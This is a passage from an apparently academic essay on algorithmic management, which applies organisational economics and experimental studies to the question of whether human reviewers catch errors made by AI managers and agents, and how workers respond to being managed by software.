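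Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large organisations that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing. Courier and warehouse work seems close to the kind they had in mind. If software logs arrivals from door badges, the exception for a late bus disappears unless a programmer thought to include it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later applied the idea, in *Automated Discretion* (2020), to organisations that use data science to choose where to intervene. The designers of a score learned from data also have discretion, but they may not know what rule the score applies.

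Human officials have an advantage in unfamiliar cases because they can ask what a rule is for while applying it. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the researchers Alkhatib and Bernstein argued that "street-level algorithms" cannot do this. In their account, these algorithms make illogical decisions in novel cases, offer no recourse, and improve only after engineers supply new data, which is too late for the person concerned. Agents built on language models weaken this argument, because they can reason about a broken lift that their instructions never mentioned. The same paper cites a proposal by Pääkkönen and colleagues to put human discretion where a system is most uncertain. That should help with cases the system flags as doubtful, but the courier's fraud score may have been wrong and still have carried high confidence.

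### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why a person can have formal authority without real authority. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more than the boss and wants roughly the same things, overruling him will usually make matters worse, so the boss's best choice is to rubber-stamp his proposal.

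In their model, the boss becomes fully informed with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α lies between zero and one and measures how far their interests agree (it has nothing to do with Williamson's α). If neither is informed, they do nothing. With g(E) as the cost of the boss's effort, her expected payoff is

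E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Each extra unit of E therefore gains her (1 − αe)·B. She gains less from looking into the matter herself when the subordinate is better informed or his aims are closer to hers.

Suppose the boss is a warehouse supervisor and the subordinate is an AI manager that recommends dismissals, which she has the right to refuse. Getting a case right is worth $1,000 to the firm, and a proper investigation costs $50 of her time. If αe is 0.8, investigating gains $200 on average, so she should do it. If an upgrade raises αe to 0.98, investigating gains only $20, and a conscientious supervisor will sign without looking. The upgrade has then shifted real authority from her to the software.

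However, the $1,000 covers only the firm's loss from a wrongful dismissal, such as a recruitment fee, and the picker might lose her flat. If the supervisor added $20,000 for the harm to the picker, the expected gain from investigating would be 2 percent of $21,000, or $420, which would make it worthwhile. So whether rubber-stamping is sensible depends a good deal on whose losses the supervisor counts.

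Real authority also moves to subordinates when a boss is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve a document if they get involved only once it arrives. A supervisor who receives a list of forty dismissals at four o'clock, to take effect at five, is in a similar position.

In the original model, a boss who gives up control gets more initiative from subordinates. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to find anything out, while one with real authority shows initiative. Software doesn't depend on this incentive, so a firm that hands control to it doesn't gain this benefit, though it may gain speed and low costs. The people working with the software are now the ones who lose initiative. If a supervisor's suggestions never change a decision, she will stop asking why the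 pickers are late.

Workers may also keep what they know to themselves. Aghion and Tirole show that when the two sides' aims differ enough, a subordinate tells the boss less, because the boss might use the information against the subordinate's interests. A courier who has found a shortcut might mention it to a dispatcher she trusts, but hide it from an app that would then allow her less time for deliveries.

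In the model, a firm may also benefit from a middle manager who is slightly more lenient than its owners. Owners often leave layoffs and discipline to managers whose aims lie between the owners' and the staff's. Aghion and Tirole suggest that this limits how much staff expect to suffer from having no say, and so makes them more willing to join the firm and use their initiative. Software that carried out the owners' wishes exactly would remove that protection. The owners could program it to be lenient, but this would reassure staff only if they believed the owners wouldn't change the setting.

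### Effort drifts to what the firm measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. A factory that pays by the piece has the same problem when it can count output but not judge its quality, or when workers can raise output by wearing out the machines. Because attention is limited, rewarding one task draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage may be the best contract, even when the firm can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

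Suppose a warehouse picker collects 100 items an hour, but spends one hour of each shift restacking unsafe pallets and helping newcomers, which saves the firm $30 in broken stock. The firm then installs an AI manager that pays her five cents an item. Restacking and helping for an hour now costs her $5 in lost pay, so she spends the hour picking instead. The firm gets 100 more items, worth $20 to it, but pays her $5 for them and loses $30 of stock, leaving it $15 worse off. Putting sensors on the pallets would help until she neglected something else that nobody records, perhaps the newcomers. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a mostly fixed wage.

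The people who check an AI manager face the same incentives. A firm can count the cases a reviewer closes in an hour more easily than it can judge how carefully she considered them. If she can agree with the system in one click but must write an explanation to disagree, and her bonus depends on speed, she will often agree.

### Independent checks

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, studied how many people should have to approve a project. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator accepts it, while in a polyarchy any one of them can accept it. Requiring more approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones, so the best number depends on how often each mistake occurs, how much harm it does and how much each evaluation costs.

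A firm that dismisses workers only when the system flags them and a reviewer approves is a hierarchy of this kind. Suppose the system wrongly flags 2 percent of a firm's 10,000 workers for dismissal, and an independent reviewer approves 10 percent of those wrong flags. The system then wrongly flags 200 people, and the firm wrongly dismisses 20 of them. The reviewer prevents nine out of ten wrongful dismissals, though she will also spare some people whom the firm had good reason to dismiss.

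Now suppose that she copies the system nine times in ten and judges only the remaining case for herself. The share of wrong flags she passes is

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.91

and the firm wrongly dismisses 1.82 percent of its workers, or 182 out of 10,000. An organisation chart would show the same safeguard in both firms, since a human being approves every dismissal in each.

A reviewer who sees only the data that produced the flag can also lose her independence, even if she copies nobody. Adding a second reviewer helps little if he gets the same file. If his judgement were independent, he would cut the 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent, but two people who read the same misleading log will tend to pass the same wrong flags. Phoning the courier would probably help more than adding a second reviewer.

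### One fault, many workers

Replacing many managers with one system also changes how mistakes are distributed. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, modelled who appoints managers and found that their quality varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A central decision-maker can do a lot of good or a lot of harm, whereas the good and bad choices of many separate decision-makers partly cancel out.

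The same reasoning explains why correlated errors matter even when an AI manager makes fewer errors on average. Suppose 100 dispatchers each manage 100 couriers, and each dispatcher has a 5 percent chance every year of adopting a foolish rule that harms all of her couriers, such as treating every late delivery as theft. On average, 500 couriers are harmed each year. If the dispatchers' errors are independent, the chance that 2,000 or more couriers are harmed in the same year is below one in a million. If a single AI system with a 2 percent annual chance of adopting such a rule replaces the dispatchers, the average falls to 200 couriers a year, but all 10,000 are harmed at once in one year out of 50 on average.

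It isn't obvious which arrangement is better. Fewer people suffer under the system on average, so someone who cared only about the average would choose it. But a courier whom one dispatcher treats unfairly can ask for a transfer, which wouldn't help if the software had the same fault at every depot. A firm would also learn very little about the bad year from ten years without one, because a system with a 2 percent yearly risk has about an 82 percent chance of getting through a decade without incident.

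### How many reviewers it takes

A firm could in principle have a person review every decision, but it could need nearly as many reviewers as it once had supervisors. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that an AI manager makes five decisions a week about each of 100,000 workers, or 500,000 in total. If 1 percent are wrong, it makes 5,000 errors a week. Reviewing all 500,000 decisions at 20 minutes each would take about 167,000 hours. With a 35-hour week, the firm would need roughly 4,760 full-time reviewers, or about one for every 21 workers.

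Most firms would wait for complaints instead. In a version of this that Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation", the subordinate acts without asking, and the boss steps in afterwards only if the loss justifies the cost of reversing the decision. Suppose workers appeal 30 percent of the wrong decisions and 1 percent of the right ones. The firm then receives 6,450 appeals, of which 1,500 are justified and 4,950 are not.

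| Policy | Cases reviewed a week | Reviewers | Minutes per case | Errors nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every decision | 500,000 | 4,762 | 20 | 0 |
| Review appeals properly | 6,450 | 62 | 20 | 3,500 |
| Review appeals with a small team | 6,450 | 10 | 3.3 | 3,500 |

A company of that size can afford sixty-two reviewers, but 3,500 errors a week never reach them. With ten reviewers, each appeal gets about three minutes, which is enough to reread the system's reasons but little else. Because 77 percent of the appeals are unjustified, a reviewer in a hurry would also discover that she can be right that often by rejecting every one.

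The 30 percent is an average, and it probably hides large differences. A courier who loses her account has a strong reason to appeal, but one who loses $4 because the app mistimed her wait at a restaurant would have to give up half an hour of paid work to get it back. Correcting the error would also cost the firm more than $4. If the same fault takes $4 from each of 10,000 couriers, they lose $40,000 in total, yet none of them has enough at stake to complain. Couriers also can't appeal errors they don't know about, such as the software failing to offer them good shifts.

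### Who gets the blame

A worker who can't get a decision changed may at least want someone to answer for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in highly automated systems the nearest human operator tends to get the blame, even if they had little control. The title compares this operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

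Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that the focus on the operators drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

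The warehouse supervisor who signed forty dismissals in an hour could easily become a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Her signature is on every letter, and if a court finds one of the dismissals unlawful, the company can point out that she had the power to refuse. Nuclear accidents are an imperfect guide to her situation because they unfold in minutes and attract investigators, while a supervisor has some time to object and her mistakes seldom make the news. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does.

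Stark and Vanden Broeck, in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, describe what looks like the opposite problem, in which nobody is to blame. In early twentieth-century factories, accountability ran up a chain of command. On a platform, they argue, it runs around a triangle of the operator, the people who provide the service and the customers. A customer who gives a courier two stars influences her access to work, but he isn't her boss and may not know how his rating is used. The operator can say that it only added up the ratings. Stark and Vanden Broeck conclude that accountability becomes "distributed, deflected, and denied".

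Their triangle describes platforms, but a conventional employer that buys an AI manager can spread responsibility in a similar way among the vendor, itself and the supervisor. The vendor can say that its product only makes recommendations and that the customer chose the threshold. The employer can say that it relied on expert software and had a person approve each case. The supervisor can say that she was told to follow the score. All of this may be true, but the dismissed picker still has nobody to argue with. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a firm does best when it makes one person responsible for each task, which is a separate reason to dislike the arrangement.

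The two accounts of blame may both be right about different cases. After a large, public harm, investigators look for someone to hold responsible, and the supervisor is the easiest person to identify. Nobody does this when the harm is small and private, so everyone involved can pass the complaint along. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing scandals with ordinary complaints.

### The case for a single system

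People who favour AI managers can fairly object that human judgement, presented so far as a safeguard, often causes harm. The Dutch official who thought girls could sew was exercising discretion, and so is a supervisor who excuses her friends. Bovens and Zouridis, who worry about system designers, also write that an expert system "will not look out the window" to see whether an applicant came by car. They cite research on similar agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on technology in front-line public services, suggests that the technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but may weaken professional and relational ones.

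*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is sceptical of human oversight as a remedy, and cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues suggesting that algorithms make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. AI has improved greatly since then. Deciding what to do about missed shifts takes more than predicting who will miss them, but a manager's poor predictions will often lead to poor decisions.

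People in human hierarchies also hide mistakes. Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, argues that managers slant their reports to protect themselves, so the chief executive sees a sanitised picture of the company. Lin quotes the head of a payments company, who said of connecting workers with decision-makers, "Humans were never good at it anyway." Even so, Lin reserves accountability for people, arguing that it requires a moral agency that AI systems do not have. Human errors are also not always independent, though the example with 100 dispatchers assumed they were. If most of the dispatchers share a prejudice against the same ethnic group, couriers from that group will suffer across depots, and no log will record the prejudice.

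The strongest argument for a single system is that a firm can inspect and repair it. An auditor can rerun 10,000 old decisions with the workers' sex changed and count how many come out differently. She can't run that test on a human supervisor, who may not know why he made a particular decision. Once the auditor finds a fault in the system, an engineer can correct it for everyone overnight, whereas retraining 100 dispatchers takes months and some will ignore the training.

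Correlated errors are dangerous because they affect so many people, but for the same reason they are easier to find and take less work to fix than unrelated ones. Suppose one fault, such as a badly mapped apartment block, causes 500 of the 5,000 weekly errors and so affects one decision in every thousand. If reviewers check 3,000 random decisions a week, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case caused by that fault. At 20 minutes per decision, this takes 29 people instead of 4,760, and they don't have to wait for anyone to appeal.

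The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees such a case will recognise the error. If her file contains only a phone location and a postal address, she can check a hundred of these cases and approve them all. The firm must also be willing to correct the error, and it may leave one that saves it money in place long after someone has found it. Fixing the program doesn't by itself repay the wages that workers have already lost. Still, a firm that samples decisions at random, lets its reviewers phone the workers and gives someone the power to change the system could plausibly correct more errors than a hundred dispatchers would. The theories in this section don't show that this can't work, but they give reasons to expect that many firms won't do it, because it costs money and the workers bear most of the losses.

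### Four predictions

Taken together, the theories predict four things about firms that put an AI manager in charge and keep some people to oversee it.

1. Reviewers will mostly agree with the system, including when it is wrong. A high rate of agreement does not establish this by itself, since a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99 percent of the time would agree 99 percent of the time. The test is how often reviewers approve decisions that a researcher knows to be mistaken. If they catch most of those, even under time pressure, the prediction fails.

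2. Supervisors will keep the responsibility for decisions and lose real authority over them. Their names will stay on the warnings and dismissals, but they will rarely change one, and they will have to justify it when they do. Supervisors who often overrule the system without trouble would be evidence against this, and so would contracts that make the vendor answer for its errors.

3. Appeals will catch only errors that workers can see and that cost them a lot. Appeal records should therefore be full of closed accounts and dismissals, with few cases about small deductions or shifts that the software never offered. A random audit could show whether the errors that nobody appealed are really of a different kind.

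4. Faults will hit many workers together, as the theories of control loss also predict. Investigators should be able to trace groups of wrong decisions to a shared cause, such as a software update, a threshold or a bad data source. If they can't, firms will have to find the system's mistakes one at a time.

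## Experiments on people who review a machine's decisions

Researchers can test whether reviewers approve a system's mistakes by planting errors, or by using cases whose outcome is already recorded, and counting how many mistakes the reviewers miss. A company's own records are a poor substitute because usually nobody knows which decisions were mistakes.

Psychologists call the habit of deferring to a machine automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green's 2021 review, describes two kinds of error that it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a supervisor might overlook a harassment complaint because her dashboard shows no warnings. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. The supervisor might sign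 a dismissal that the system recommended but the attendance log contradicts.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased AI when they choose job candidates. The 528 participants, all living in the United States, had four minutes per job to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. The fifth had a résumé for a different occupation. Other volunteers had already rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good.

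Each participant chose candidates once without advice, then with simulated AI advice that was balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Wilson and colleagues set the moderate level by measuring how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates. Some participants saw advice that was equally biased against white candidates.

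Without advice, participants gave white candidates most of the places for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, about 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the advice severely favoured white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it severely favoured non-white candidates. With moderate bias, the choices matched the advice almost exactly. Even participants who called the advice poor shifted their choices substantially toward it when it favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

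This is strong evidence that reviewers pass on a system's bias, but weaker evidence that they approve bad decisions. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the AI's preference between them did not choose a worse candidate. The harm appears only across many cases, when a firm has interviewed mostly one race, and each participant saw the severely biased advice just once. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so participants had no clearly bad recommendation to reject. Participants still picked that candidate in 15 percent of trials, which Wilson and colleagues excluded because they suggested inattention. The participants were members of the public judging invented people, although those with hiring experience did not behave noticeably differently.

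### Recruiters with better and worse machines

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. In the paper's model, as in Aghion and Tirole's, a recruiter checks a case only if the chance of an error justifies the effort. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer, and that the effort of checking is a tenth as bad for the recruiter as a wrong decision. If the AI has an 80 percent chance of being right in each case, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI has a 95 percent chance of being right in each case, she checks none and gets 5 percent wrong, so her decisions are worse than with the weaker AI.

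Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI, while others had an AI that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly 100 percent of the time. Those with AI learned its accuracy from the instructions. Recruiters earned about $40 for the hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

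The table gives the approximate results for the 32 applications that counted, after Dell’Acqua's statistical adjustments.

| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

In line with the model, recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a statistically significant difference. But their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The paper's best-known claim, that recruiters did worse with the better AI, depends on a second score that combines whether each decision was right with how confident the recruiter felt. The difference on that score was of borderline statistical significance.

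Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters using the 85 percent AI scored 74 percent, when they would have scored 85 percent by accepting all its advice. In every 100 applications, they overruled roughly ten more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this. He also doubts that the headline result would replicate, partly because the instructions said one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have mattered more than the difference in accuracy.

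The recruiters disagreed with the AI that was 85 percent accurate in about a quarter of cases, and with the nearly perfect one in about 15 percent, even though the instructions said it was right more than 99 percent of the time. They mostly agreed with the AI, as predicted, but they were not rubber-stamping its answers. The more serious problem was that they often disagreed in the wrong cases. A firm that saw its reviewers overrule the system a quarter of the time might conclude that its oversight was working well.

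The task left the recruiters with little to contribute, since they saw only a few sections of each CV and could not phone the applicant. The more experienced recruiters benefited more than others from the AI that was 75 percent accurate but less from the nearly perfect one, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

### Risk scores in courts and lending

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, November 2019) reports experiments with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants made predictions about loan applicants, or about whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or get arrested again if a court released them. They did this with and without a computer-generated risk score, which the researchers presented in several ways. The defendants came from records of 47,141 people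 whom courts had released, so Green and Chen knew what each had gone on to do.

Almost every way of presenting the score made people's predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own under any of them, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to it with racial bias. Green and Chen (2019) had already found in *Disparate Interactions* that people raised their risk estimates in response to a score more for black defendants than for white ones. All of these participants were lay people, and Green and Chen say that judges and loan officers might behave differently.

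A score might also change what people care about. A court has to weigh the risk of releasing someone against that person's liberty, and the score measures only the risk. Green and Chen (2020) examined this question in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk on their experiments, reports that people who saw the scores became more averse to risk. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a courier's fraud score could think more about fraud and less about the harm to an honest courier who loses her income.

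*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review by Green, suggests that professionals also have trouble reviewing a machine's decisions. It covers 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and compares what they require of people with what research shows people can do. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the score recommended for release. They also tended to treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The review concludes that agencies should have to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

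Police officers trusted the machine too much and judges trusted it too little, possibly because both groups were avoiding the mistake that would get them into trouble. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may end up in the newspapers, while few people will ever learn that a detained defendant would have been harmless. If this explanation is right, people who review an AI manager's decisions would tend to uphold suspensions, because reinstating a cheat can embarrass them and locking out an honest courier usually can't. None of these studies tests the explanation directly.

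### When managers overruled the system

Studies inside firms have the advantage of real managers and real consequences. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. If these managers had overruled it because they had spotted something in an interview, they should have ended up with better staff.

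The managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways. How long people stay is also only one measure of a good hire. A manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays for three. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers usually overrule a test for good reasons.

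Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override software that recommended which products to stock (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, 2020). On average, the overrides reduced profitability by almost 6 percent, but they helped for products whose sales were still growing. A plausible reason is that the software had little sales history for these products, while the merchants knew things about the market that weren't yet in the data. For older products, the sales history probably already reflected most of what the merchants knew.

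Child welfare staff have also made useful overrides. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm's score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Green's review, which is otherwise pessimistic, cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) that found staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. The staff could see the details of the report as well as the score, so they could notice when the score did not fit the case.

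In the courier example, a reviewer who knows the neighbourhood, or who phones the courier, is like the merchant with a new product. A reviewer who has only the location log and a hunch that the courier is honest is closer to the hiring managers. Her overrides could easily make the firm's decisions worse, even if each one felt humane to her.

### Watching an agent work

All of these reviewers looked at a single recommendation, such as a score or a name on a list. An agent carries out a long series of steps, and it is not obvious which ones a supervisor should check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who regularly supervise AI agents that write code. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews show what developers say they check, but not how many errors they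 miss.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided large jobs into small ones whose results they could test. Afterwards, they reviewed the output. They rarely watched the agent while it was working. One developer said of the steps between the plan and the result, "I don't care what it does in between." Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning.

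Developers often took shortcuts even in the final review. They treated a sound plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd. When they didn't know the programming language or library, some trusted the agent. They were stricter when they would be held responsible for the result. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

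One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is a sensible way to catch random errors, but it does little to catch errors caused by a fact missing from the prompt, just as a second reviewer does little to catch errors caused by a fact missing from the file both reviewers read.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of material, and the developers seem to have had few alternatives. The agents produced a great deal of code, which the developers understood less well than code they had written themselves. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, it might also change something else, so the developer had to review the work again. Reviewing an agent's work can therefore take up the time the agent saved, unless the supervisor reads less carefully.

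Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of AI agents weakens over time. Agents produce steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, and they repeatedly stop to ask for permission. After enough harmless requests, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Supervisors who no longer do the work themselves also gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating people out of review duty, and giving reviewers regular practice at the underlying work.

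Their argument draws on earlier research, not a new measurement, and much of that research concerns older kinds of automation. Faster agents do not necessarily weaken oversight. An agent could use some of the time it saves to gather evidence for the reviewer, or to find the five decisions out of 500 that most need her attention, though it would still miss the errors it made with confidence.

Code is also easier to check than management, because developers can run tests. If an agent writes next week's schedule for 1,200 couriers, a supervisor can confirm that every shift has a courier and that nobody exceeds the legal hours. But she has no comparable test for whether the agent has given one courier the worst shifts for a month because it misread a message about childcare.

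### When review adds accuracy

The best-supported condition for useful review is that reviewers have information the machine lacks. Overrides helped when merchants knew about new products and when child welfare staff knew the details of a case, but did harm when recruiters had little beyond a few sections of a CV. A firm can give reviewers such information by letting them phone workers, or by using software to collect evidence rather than make decisions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tried something similar, randomly assigning 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Interviews by the AI led to 12 percent more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. The study shows that a firm can automate interviews and still leave the decisions to people, but it didn't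 test whether people catch an AI's errors.

The evidence for giving reviewers more time is less direct. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 50% longer on each application when they had the weaker AI, but did not clearly get more of them right. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so they did not compare time limits. Reviewers probably need time to review well, since they can't use information they haven't read, but extra minutes with an uninformative file are unlikely to help much.

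Reviewers also need to find out whether their past overrides were right. Green and Chen's participants could not judge their own accuracy, and people who can't do that have no good way to know when to trust themselves over the machine. Dell’Acqua told all the recruiters whether they were right on the first 12 applications, so the experiment can't show how much this feedback helped. Twelve cases are also very few. A reviewer whose system is wrong 2 percent of the time would see on average one error in 50 cases, and could take months to learn what its errors look like.

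Reviewers of personnel decisions never get feedback on some of their mistakes. Green and Chen had to leave out defendants whom courts had detained, because nobody could know what they would have done if released. An employer has the same problem with dismissals. If a reviewer wrongly saves a worker's job, she may hear about it when he misses another shift, but if she wrongly approves a dismissal, she will never see the good work he would have done. She will therefore learn more readily from experience that she has been too lenient than that she has been too severe.

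Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree without suffering for it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, regards a human check as weak evidence of safety unless the person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. That is very plausible, but these experiments barely test authority. Nobody in Wilson's or Dell'Acqua's studies had an hourly target for closing cases or a boss who had paid for the software. Working for an employer could make reviewers more careful, because their jobs depend on the result, or more deferential, because they won't get into trouble for agreeing with the system.

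The experiments were also short, and participants reviewed decisions about strangers. An hour of screening can't reproduce the boredom of doing the job for more than a year, so the results are probably too optimistic. On the other hand, a supervisor who has worked with someone for years knows things about them that no participant could, though she may also have favourites.

Firms could learn more by experimenting on their own procedures. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which researchers gave a working judge risk scores for a random selection of real cases and withheld them for the rest. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone with people who see a prediction, and with people who see both a prediction and the evidence for it. An employer could run the same comparison on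 proposed suspensions, and could mix in old cases that it knows the system got wrong. If reviewers caught most of those errors and upheld most of the correct decisions, the firm would have good reason to think its oversight worked, at least for the kinds of error it already knew about.

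## Experiments on workers who answer to a machine

The courier whose app flagged her for faking deliveries knew at once that the app was wrong. The company will learn what went wrong only if she complains. She may instead put up with the error, look for a way to fool the software, or move to another app.

To study how workers respond to being managed by software, researchers randomly assign some people to a human manager and others to software, or to what they believe is software. Random assignment matters because people who choose to work for an app may differ from those who choose a human manager.

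### The same orders from a person or a machine

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where pickers collect goods from shelves according to lists. Half the pickers received their lists from a person. The other half scanned a bar code and received lists that seemed to come from an algorithm. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

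Pickers who thought an algorithm was in charge worked 16 to 18 percent more efficiently than the other group and rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the typical picker who thought an algorithm was in charge found the process fairer than about 84 percent of the other group did. A second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. In an online study, Americans who imagined doing the job also thought the algorithm was fairer.

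UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the first experiment had only 50 pickers, paid by the hour, and that the gains were largest among those who cared most about fairness. A plausible explanation is that these pickers suspected the person handing out lists of favouring friends, and that this suspicion, though unfounded, slowed them down.

Because the lists were equally demanding, the experiment doesn't show whether software assigns work better than managers do. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested this question at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly assigned legal analysts to receive cases from their managers or from a program that evened out workloads and accounted for legal deadlines. The data cover 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

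Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished about 40 percent of them on time. The program reduced that share by five percentage points, apparently because managers had been giving the complex cases to experienced analysts. Managers also knew who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the program's data did not include. When the agency ran the program, it had not yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts on the list, so the program assigned cases to them without any information about them.

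Some of the automation helped. The agency also gave analysts suggested completion dates for a random subset of cases. These dates raised on-time completion by about four percentage points, mostly when a manager had chosen the cases. Neither change affected the size of fines or how often firms appealed. A program might have done better if it had data on analysts' experience or let managers override it.

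The two experiments are compatible. Workers can find a machine's assignments fairer even when the machine knows too little to assign the work well.

### When the machine judges the work

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 employees of a large financial services company. They randomly assigned each employee to get performance feedback from either an AI system or a manager, and separately randomized which of the two the employee was told it came from. Some employees were therefore told that AI feedback came from a manager, or the reverse.

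AI-generated feedback improved performance by 12.9 percent compared with managers' feedback. It covered more mistakes and included more ways to correct each one. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI performed 5.4 percent worse than those who believed it came from a manager, whatever its true source. If the two effects multiply, employees at a firm that used AI openly would still perform about 7 percent better than those at a firm that used managers.

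Employees who thought they were getting AI feedback trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs. The effect was weaker among people who had been at the company longer, perhaps because they had colleagues to support them. If a firm kept the AI secret to avoid this, an employee who wanted to dispute her feedback would take it up with a manager who had not written it.

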